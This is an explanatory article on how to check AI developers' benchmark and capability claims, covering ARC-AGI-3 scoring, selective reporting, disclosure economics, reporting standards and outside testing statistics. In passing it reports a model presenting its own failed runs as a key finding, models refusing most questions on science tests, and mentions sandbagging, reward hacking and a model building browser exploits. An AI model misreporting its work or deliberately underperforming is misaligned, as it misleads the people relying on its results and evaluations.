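# Checking AI developers' claims about what their systems can and cannot do

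## What a capability claim says, and what the developer controls

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can, or cannot, do a kind of task under stated conditions. Developers make such claims when they launch a product and in the accompanying safety documents. Buyers, investors and governments act on these claims. Developers also hold most of the evidence, including the system itself, the details of the test and the failed runs, and they often decide who else may examine it.

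On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the system "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the system scored 99.9% with one test setup and 62.7% with another.

The 99.9% score mattered a great deal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while ARC Prize declined to draw that conclusion. To check the score, a reader would need to know which version of Astra was tested, on which games, with what software around it, at what cost, after how many tries and under what scoring rule. They would also need to know whether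 anyone left results out.

### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, look inside it and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, but outsiders can reach Astra only through products such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers and get answers back. The customer sees the answers but has to take the company's word for what produced them.

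On its own, a language model takes in text or images and produces text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a harness, also called scaffolding, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and instructions. An agent is a model with a harness that works through a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The budget is the number of attempts and the amount of time, money and tokens the system may use on a task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write and that developers bill for.

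A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. The AI developer Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial, the logic that scores it a grader, and the full record of what the system did a transcript. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

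### The parts of a claim

A score like Astra's depends on seven choices. The table shows who normally makes each one and who made it for ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's launch post and ARC Prize's testing policy.

| Part of the claim | Who normally decides | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer | A research or API version; ChatGPT's output may differ slightly |
| Tasks | The benchmark's owner, or the developer for an in-house test | A "semi-private" set that ARC Prize does not publish |
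| Harness | Whoever runs the test | For the 99.9%, one that uses OpenAI's own memory features |
| Budget | Whoever runs the test | $18,817 for the 99.9% run |
| Number of attempts | Whoever runs the test | One run per setting, without averaging |
| Scoring | The benchmark's owner | Number of actions, compared with a human baseline |
| Published results | Each party, for its own tests | OpenAI prints the best score at any effort setting |

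The ARC-AGI-3 percentage depends on which levels a system finishes and how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline, so it is easy to misread as the share of games solved. In examples from ARC Prize's documentation, a system that takes 10 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 1.0. A system that takes 20 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01, so the score falls with the square of the ratio of the system's actions to the baseline. Later levels carry more weight, so a system that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most (1+2+3+4)/15, or 66.7%, on that game. Reasoning steps and tool calls do not count as actions. A system can therefore compute between moves for as long as its budget allows without lowering its score, which is one reason to report the budget beside the score.

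Written rules do not always determine how much is spent on a run either. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs in its results table cost more than $17,000.

Control over the tasks matters because of contamination, which occurs when test questions, answers or close variants were in the model's training data or the model can look them up during the test. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose owner keeps the questions from developers. This defence is partial for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the tester must send the questions there. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain the data, and it calls this test set "semi-private" because some of it could still leak.

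For in-house tests, the developer makes all seven choices. OpenAI's launch tables include several benchmarks it labels internal. One measures how often the model makes misleading statements about its own capabilities. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for the method in Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a launch. They found "barely any details about the evaluation" and no count of the test items, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

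A developer's choice of which results to publish can matter as much as any setting. OpenAI notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum makes little difference when all effort settings give similar scores, but it makes a large difference when scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, as Astra's did in ARC Prize's standard harness.

Gaps of this kind are normal. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to re-run the test. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. Part of the collection comes from scraped leaderboards, so some settings may exist in documents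 that the researchers' software missed.

A second finding, that only one party had reported anything for 98.2% of pairings, is harder to explain away. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. ARC Prize attributes such disagreement to differences in the choice of data, prompting and many other factors. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun to draft guidance, but its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

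### "At least once", "reliably" and "cannot"

How much of this information a reader needs depends on the claim. If the claim is that a system can do something at least once, a single example is enough to prove it, no matter how many attempts failed first, provided that others can reproduce or check the example. Alongside Astra, OpenAI released a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240. A number theorist can check that proof without access to the model. The proof doesn't show how much of the work Astra did. OpenAI writes that Astra "helped establish" the result, and a reader who wants to know more has to consult the record of the work, which OpenAI released in abridged form.

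A claim that a system does something reliably must be supported by a sample of tries. Suppose a system succeeds on 75% of its tries at a task, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic's guide calls these two measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of tries. With ten tries, pass@k is close to 100% and pass^k is below 6%.

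Samples also have to be larger than intuition suggests. A system that fails 14% of the time would still succeed in twenty out of twenty tries about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). And the tasks must resemble the ones users will bring. Even an honest launch video shows only that something worked at least once.

Developers also claim that a system cannot do something, usually something dangerous. A single success refutes such a claim, but no number of failures quite proves it. A system that succeeds in 1% of tries has about a 60% chance of failing fifty times in a row. The test may also be faulty. Anthropic's engineers believe that when a leading model never succeeds in many trials, the task is most often broken. Running more trials makes it less likely that testers will miss a rare success, but only for the setup they test, because a system that fails with a poor harness may succeed with a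 better one.

The value of a "cannot" claim depends on elicitation, the effort testers made to draw out the system's best performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises reporting such a result as a lower bound. The system might also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test, which presupposes some evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it is being tested. A tester can defend the narrower statement that the system did not do the task with this harness, this budget and this much effort.

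### Error, selective reporting and fraud

A claim can mislead in ways that call for different remedies. In the simplest case, the developer has made a mistake, such as a bug in a grader, a file missing from a task, or a limit set too low. A related fault is reward hacking that the developer fails to notice, in which a system gets credit without doing the task. OpenAI's launch post contains a small example of a limit set too low. The company's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on a test of attacks against browser software. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the score to a cap of 300 turns, since the model reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Publishing the setup is a good remedy for error because others can then find the fault or repeat the test.

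Repeating a published test does little to expose selective reporting, in which every printed number is accurate but the omissions mislead. A developer might run a test six ways and print only the best result, or drop the benchmark on which a rival won. Anyone who repeats the published test will still get the published score. To detect the selection, an outsider needs a record of all the runs, or a public commitment, made in advance, about which tests the developer will run and report. Such commitments are very rare. Reuel and colleagues included a field for them in their records of 635 benchmarks, and it was empty in every record.

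In fraud, the developer reports a result that it knows it did not get, or tests one system and attributes the score to another. Asking for more disclosure does little here, because a company willing to invent a result can also invent the description of the test. Outsiders need evidence that the company could not tailor, and the company must stand to lose something if it is caught. Fraud can be hard to distinguish from selective reporting. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 scores that came from an internal build rather than the public one, and Yann LeCun later said that the company had fudged them, according to The Next Web.

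Outsiders often cannot tell which of these has happened. After the Astra launch, Fortune magazine compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that five figures had changed, The Next Web reports. Astra's score on the internal test of misleading statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and a mathematics score for a rival model from Anthropic went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Reuel and Hardy spoke of "benchmaxxing", re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought it routine for scores to change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that developers state what changed when they revise one. The archived copies are consistent with both the innocent and the critical explanation,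 and OpenAI holds the logs that could show which is correct.

### Replication, evaluation and audit

Replication means repeating the developer's own test under the same conditions to see whether the result holds up. Evaluation is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any activity that measures or characterises AI systems or the organisations that operate them, so an evaluator can choose tasks the developer never tried and could, for example, test Astra on a fresh set of games. The paper defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor could ask for the log of every run before the launch and compare it with what OpenAI published.

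What an evaluator can establish depends on their access to the system. An ordinary API customer has black-box access and sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values or records, and white-box access includes the weights and the model's internal workings. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of safety and security claims. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor can rule out significant deception as well as error only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

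People who work on the problem disagree about where the main effort should go. Some think developers should publish enough about their own tests for readers to judge the results. Others want outsiders to test the released product, preferably on tasks the developer has not seen. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need access to non-public evidence. This access can extend to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the developer's premises or systems. Still others favor technical proofs that require no trust in the developer, such as an attestation, which is a signed report from hardware stating which code ran on it.

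## The case for relying on developers' own reports

One option is to leave most of the checking to developers, provided they publish their methods and results in enough detail. Developers know their models better than anyone else, and can test them before release, compare them with earlier versions and run them without their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their models and concludes that outside assessments can complement their work but do not replace it. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

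Developers can also put more resources into elicitation than outsiders can. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, its staff estimated the worst case of a malicious user retraining them to give dangerous help with biology or cyberattacks, by doing the retraining themselves. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), this took infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major laboratories have. OpenAI therefore asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the experiment. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

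A developer also has a reputation to protect. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that topping the leaderboards can help AI companies win customers and hire engineers. A company caught inflating its scores puts both at risk. Developers do publish unflattering results. OpenAI's launch post shows Astra scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. The same post discloses that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a finding from OpenAI's own tests that the company could have left out.

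### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have argued that such candour should be normal even among companies that care only about profit. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls it the "unraveling" argument.

Suppose five developers have run the same test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers know that every developer has a score, can check any published score for free, and pay in proportion to the score they expect.

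1. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, which is 50. The developers with 90 and 70 would earn more by publishing, so they do.
2. Buyers now expect 30 from a silent developer, the average of 50, 30 and 10. The developer with 50 publishes.
3. The average of the two remaining scores is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and buyers can work out its score.

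The argument holds even without competition. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applies it to a single seller who will never meet the buyer again. If this seller labels a box "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst the label allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

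If the argument carried over to AI, nobody would need to force developers to disclose anything, but it rests on strong premises. Sellers must not lie, either because the law punishes lying or because they guarantee their statements. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, be able to verify what the seller discloses, and draw the right conclusion when the seller stays silent.

### How the premises fare in AI

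Grossman himself gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", a claim buyers cannot verify because the doctor has not said what "best" means. OpenAI's launch post introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which has the same defect. A benchmark score is more precise, but readers can verify it only if they know how the developer ran the test. Reuel and colleagues found that every agent benchmark result in their collection lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Agent benchmarks were also where developers were most often the only source of a score.

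When a quality is too costly to verify, Grossman suggests that the seller offer a warranty against a failure buyers can observe, as carmakers do for breakdowns. An AI developer could likewise refund customers for failed tasks, although someone would have to judge which tasks had failed.

The premise that buyers know what information the seller has is a bigger problem. Buyers know that a seller can count the apples in a box, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has run a particular test, and this is enough to stop the unraveling. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five quality levels, and only one of each pair has run the test. The five that haven't run it have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 50. If the tested developers with 30 and 10 also stay silent, buyers face seven silent companies with an average quality of (5 × 50 + 30 + 10)/7, or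 about 41. The tested developer with 50 still gains by publishing, but those with 30 and 10 are better off staying silent because buyers can't distinguish them from the companies that never ran the test.

OpenAI's launch tables have many blanks for rival models. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it left two Claude models out of three science tests because the models refuse most of the questions. OpenAI doesn't explain most of the other blanks, so a reader can't tell whether it never ran the test or ran it and left the score out.

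Readers may not hold a missing result against a company, even when they know the result exists. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the informed players correctly judged how suspicious the others would be, and those who expected more leniency withheld more. Buyers of AI services rarely get repeated feedback, because a withheld score tends to stay hidden.

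Grossman also assumes that all buyers rank the possible results in the same order. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post discusses firms that are unsure what their audience wants to hear, for which silence can be the safest choice. AI developers face this uncertainty when reporting dangerous capabilities, since a high score on a virology test may attract a drug company but alarm a regulator.

### What a good report contains

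A reporting standard can fix some of this. If everyone agrees on what a report should include, readers notice when something is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes such a standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they think the standard would extend easily to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

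Under STREAM, a developer describes the threat a test is meant to measure and gives a sample question and answer. It states the number of questions, the scoring method and the exact model version. It also reports which safeguards were active, how testers elicited the model's best performance, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is. It includes human scores or another comparison to help readers interpret the model's score. The developer also states what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, whether it set those conditions in advance, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. Outsiders can then grade the report on each point as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

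When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. They also stress that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A developer could describe a poor test perfectly, or leave out a test that nobody else knew about. Other groups have written standards for other subjects, including IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which covers models that developers run in-house.

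Developers now publish a great deal at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages, with sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Nearly 30 pages cover how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, and about one page covers hallucinations. Reuel and Hardy could not find the number of items in OpenAI's hallucination test in this document, a detail that STREAM requires.

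The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can help confirm what developers report by re-running important tests, reviewing whether the tests measure the right thing, or following the developer's reasoning from results to conclusions. They can also examine a safety claim with their own methods, which the Forum calls robustness assessment, or provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, which it calls supplementation.

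Re-running a test can expose software errors, biased scoring or surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. But assessors may need a nearly identical model and a complete record of the original procedure, which the Forum concedes are often hard to get. Reviewing the test's design requires less access but cannot catch mistakes staff made while running the test.

### How much developers disclose

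In practice, developers' reports fall well short of these standards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 that predated the standard but were among the most detailed of the time. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. None of the three included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would prove its conclusions wrong.

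A missing detail can change what a result means. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 beat o1 by 44% to 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But OpenAI did not warn readers that the easier format might hide a difference.

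*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about training data, computing power, tests, use and other matters. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. That comparison is unreliable because the index changed its criteria and added companies, but some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. No company disclosed enough about the overlap between its training data and the tests it reported for readers to judge contamination.

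Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reached a more favorable result for some large developers. They credited xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic with 80% of the documentation they looked for, while most providers were below 60%. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100, tied for last place. A developer can do well on one index and badly on the other because the two groups looked for different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, while much of Wan and colleagues' index concerns how companies obtain data and how people use the models.

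In a more recent count, from June 2026, Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation on their list, though here too their software may have missed some documents.

If the unraveling argument is right, every developer except the worst performer should disclose fully. In the transparency index, IBM scored 95, but the five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues assessed all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, customers are not treating missing information as bad news.

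### OpenAI's corrections to the Astra launch post

OpenAI published its Astra launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and put it back up later that afternoon. Forlini, reporting for Fortune, found five changed metrics in archived copies of the post, affecting at least eight scores. The last column of the table comes from a September 5 copy of the post.

| Score | First published | Changed to | On September 5 |
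|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench (coding) | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
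| Claude Opus 5, same test | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Within two days, OpenAI had restored five of the eight scores to their original values, including those on hallucinations and mathematics, where the changes had favored Astra most. Two of the three revisions it kept raised the scores of Anthropic's models. By September 10, OpenAI had also raised the FrontierMath score of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, from 87.8% to 90.2%. A company trying to inflate its lead would not have made these changes, and they are the best evidence in the episode that developers correct themselves.

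OpenAI's explanations are less reassuring. It cited noise of a few percentage points, but Fable 5.1's mathematics score fell by almost ten. A small test may explain the drop. Most of the FrontierMath scores fit a total of 41 problems, which would make the drop four problems (36/41 is 87.8% and 32/41 is 78.0%). OpenAI's two explanations for Sol's ExploitBench score are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. In a footnote it published later, it attributed the 5.5% to the 300-turn cap, which customers would not face. It also attributed the withdrawal of the post to a software bug, then to an internet outage, and finally to a reason it could not disclose, which it said was unrelated to the benchmark scores.

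Someone who read only the final post would not have known about any of this, because none of its footnotes mentions that a score has changed. With almost no effort, OpenAI could have published a dated list of corrections, which would have given readers most of what Forlini had to reconstruct from the archive. Readers still would not have known whether 2% or 4.2% was the right hallucination rate, because outsiders cannot run OpenAI's internal test.

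## The case for outside tests of the released product

Anyone who pays for access can put their own questions to Astra and check the answers. Independent testers, including ARC Prize, the research group Epoch AI and the model-ranking firm Artificial Analysis, base their case for outside tests on this. A tester who buys the product like any other customer owes the developer nothing and can publish a bad result without asking permission.

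Such a tester can also give every company's model the same tasks, which avoids the blanks in a launch table, and can choose tasks that no developer would advertise. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3 that Epoch's researchers could run without the developer's help, because anyone can download the model's weights. In a sandbox with no internet connection, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

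### The steps of an outside test

Suppose a developer announces that its model fixes 80% of the bugs that users report in popular Python programs. A careful tester would check this claim in seven steps.

1. Record the exact model version, the settings and the date, because a product name can refer to different models over time.
2. Restate the claim so that a result could contradict it. "Fixes 80% of bugs" might become "on the first try, with basic tools, produces a change that passes the project's own tests for 80% of bug reports".
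3. Choose tasks the model cannot have seen, such as bugs that users reported after its training ended, and confirm that each one is solvable.
4. Set the budget, the harness and the number of tasks in advance. A tester who decides later can stop when the score looks interesting.
5. Run every task, and keep the failed and interrupted runs.
6. Score the results by a rule written beforehand, and read some transcripts to look for broken tasks and reward hacking.
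7. Publish the scores with the transcripts, so that the developer and everyone else can look for mistakes.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows how much detail an outside test can involve. The benchmark consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch uses 484 of them because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and it calculates that leaving them out could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. It publishes its prompt and describes the tools and token limits. It also cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, where the model could otherwise find the human programmers' fix.

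Outside testers make mistakes too. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its harness, environments and token limits, and the models it re-tested scored significantly higher, so its earlier figures had understated their abilities. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. Of eight other benchmarks it examined in October 2026, Epoch verified one, found three flawed and did not have enough information to judge the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

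Testers also contradict one another. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that two outside comparisons disagreed about the models' costs, and explains that cost depends heavily on the prompts, effort setting and harness. Readers can resolve such a disagreement only if both testers have published their setups.

### How many tasks a tester needs

Suppose the tester runs 100 of these bug-fixing tasks and the model solves 70. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 61% to 79%, so the claimed 80% is just outside it. If the model's true success rate on such tasks were 80%, it would solve 70 or fewer out of 100 only about 1% of the time.

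That calculation treats the developer's 80% as exact. If the figure came from a run of 100 different tasks, it has its own margin of error, and two such runs of the same model would differ by ten points or more about one time in ten. An outsider who wants to dispute the claim therefore needs to know how large the developer's test was.

Smaller exaggerations are much harder to catch. Suppose the model's true success rate is 75%. The number of tasks needed to tell this apart from 80% is

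n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.80 − 0.75)]² ≈ 530.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall (80% power). With 100 tasks, that chance is about 25%. If the developer's figure also comes from a sample, each side needs about 1,100 tasks for 80% power.

Few testers can afford to run hundreds of tasks on the most expensive models. Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Briefcase, in which models work through source files and produce a finished piece of work. Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task and DeepSeek V4 Flash about four cents. At those prices, 530 tasks would cost over $16,000 for Fable 5 and about $21 for the DeepSeek model. Running the same 100 tasks five times is no substitute for running 500 different tasks, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the 100 tasks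 may still be unusually hard.

A tester comparing two models can learn more from a small test by giving both the same tasks and looking at where their results differ. Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 tasks and the other solves 70. If the first solved everything the second did plus ten more, the result is convincing, because all ten differences would favor the same model by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If the first solved 25 tasks that the second failed, and failed 15 that the second solved, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The overall scores are the same in both cases, which is another reason to publish results task by task.

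Some leaderboards now print margins of error. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads a test of long professional tasks with 75.5% ± 4.7, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 73.5% ± 4.9. The two-point lead is smaller than either margin, so it is weak evidence about which model is better.

### Public, semi-private and private questions

This arithmetic doesn't help if the model has already seen the questions. Testers handle this risk by dividing their questions into sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3.

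The public set has 400 training puzzles. Anyone can check them for errors and practise on them, so a high score proves little. The semi-private set has 120 puzzles, which ARC Prize has sent to commercial APIs. A further 120 puzzles are fully private. ARC Prize used these to decide the final scores in a public competition in which entrants handed over their programs, so it did not have to send the puzzles out. The best program solved 24% of them.

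Commercial developers are generally unwilling to hand over their models to outside testers, so testers have to send their questions to the developer's servers, where they arrive as readable text. If the developer keeps a log, its staff could recognise a batch of puzzles from a well-known testing organisation, work out the answers and train the next model on them. Keeping the answer key secret offers little protection, because people or a stronger model can often solve the puzzles. The questions could also leak by accident if logged requests ended up in a later training set.

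ARC Prize relies on the providers' agreement not to retain the data, so testers who set out to avoid relying on the developer's word still have to trust the developer to keep their questions secret. Secure hardware that hides the questions from the developer might remove the problem. A simpler precaution is to hold back some questions and use them only once. If a new model does much better on the old questions than on fresh ones of the same difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

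But fresh questions are expensive to make. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved. Testers avoid the problem altogether when a model's weights are published, because they can run the model on their own computers.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Testers can also get unseen tasks from real jobs. In autumn 2026, Epoch gave AI models work that its own employees do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. Epoch judged the output by the standards it applies to human work, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

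*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

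Epoch published a second round with newer models on November 17. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, but in hand-graded tests on Epoch's work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

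The October models show the opposite mismatch. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the index implies a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, yet the two had the same average on Epoch's tasks. A company choosing between models by the index could have been misled in either case.

The 17-point gap is easy to overinterpret, because with around 11 tasks it could come from two on which one model did very well and the other failed almost completely. Epoch's standards are also its own, and another employer might care less about the things Astra got wrong. The study does show convincingly that a model with high benchmark scores can still produce work that an employer would send back.

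A larger human-graded test supports the same conclusion. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI agents' work on freelance projects with that of paid professionals. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. That is nearly double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%, but low for a model that led Epoch's index when it was released.

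### What outsiders cannot reach

Outside testers have to wait until a product is available, and by then the press has usually reported the developer's own scores. Outside testers also cannot check claims about a model that the company keeps for internal use.

Outside testers can also lose access to a released model. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5 around its launch and reported scores of 87% on the easier tiers of its FrontierMath test and 88% on the hardest. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic then suspended access to the model after a US government directive. During the suspension, other testers could not repeat Epoch's work through the public service.

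### Checking that the model is the same

A company might compress a model to save money, change its hidden instructions or replace it with a newer version while still selling the product under the same name. Any of these changes could make an earlier test out of date.

Statistical tests of model identity can detect many changes to a released model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each has a characteristic spread of answers to a given prompt. The tester collects many answers at two different times, using the same prompt and settings, and measures how much the two collections differ. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the difference again, thousands of times. If very few random splits produce a difference as large as the original one, the model has probably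 changed.

Suppose a tester asks a model to pick a number from one to ten, 200 times in March and 200 times in June. The model picks seven 60% of the time in March and 45% of the time in June. If the model had not changed, a difference that large would occur only about three times in a thousand. A real test would use many prompts, because a change may affect answers about medicine but not the choice of numbers.

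A positive result shows that the answers changed, but not why, or whether the model got better or worse. A new instruction to write shorter answers could cause a positive result without affecting the model's abilities. A negative result is even weaker evidence, since a change may be too small to detect with the sample or may affect only prompts outside the test. A dishonest company could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model.

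Testers also need a trustworthy reference. For a model with published weights, they can run their own copy and compare it with what a hosting company sells. With a closed model, they have only the same company's earlier answers, so they can show that the June product differs from the March one, but not that either is the model that produced the launch scores. Developers could let testers check this by publishing the raw answers from their launch tests.

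### Safeguards that lower the score

A model may also do badly because a safeguard has intervened. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards could stop long tasks partway, according to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. Testers can count interrupted tasks separately if they can see the interruption, but a safeguard that gives no notice is a much bigger problem.

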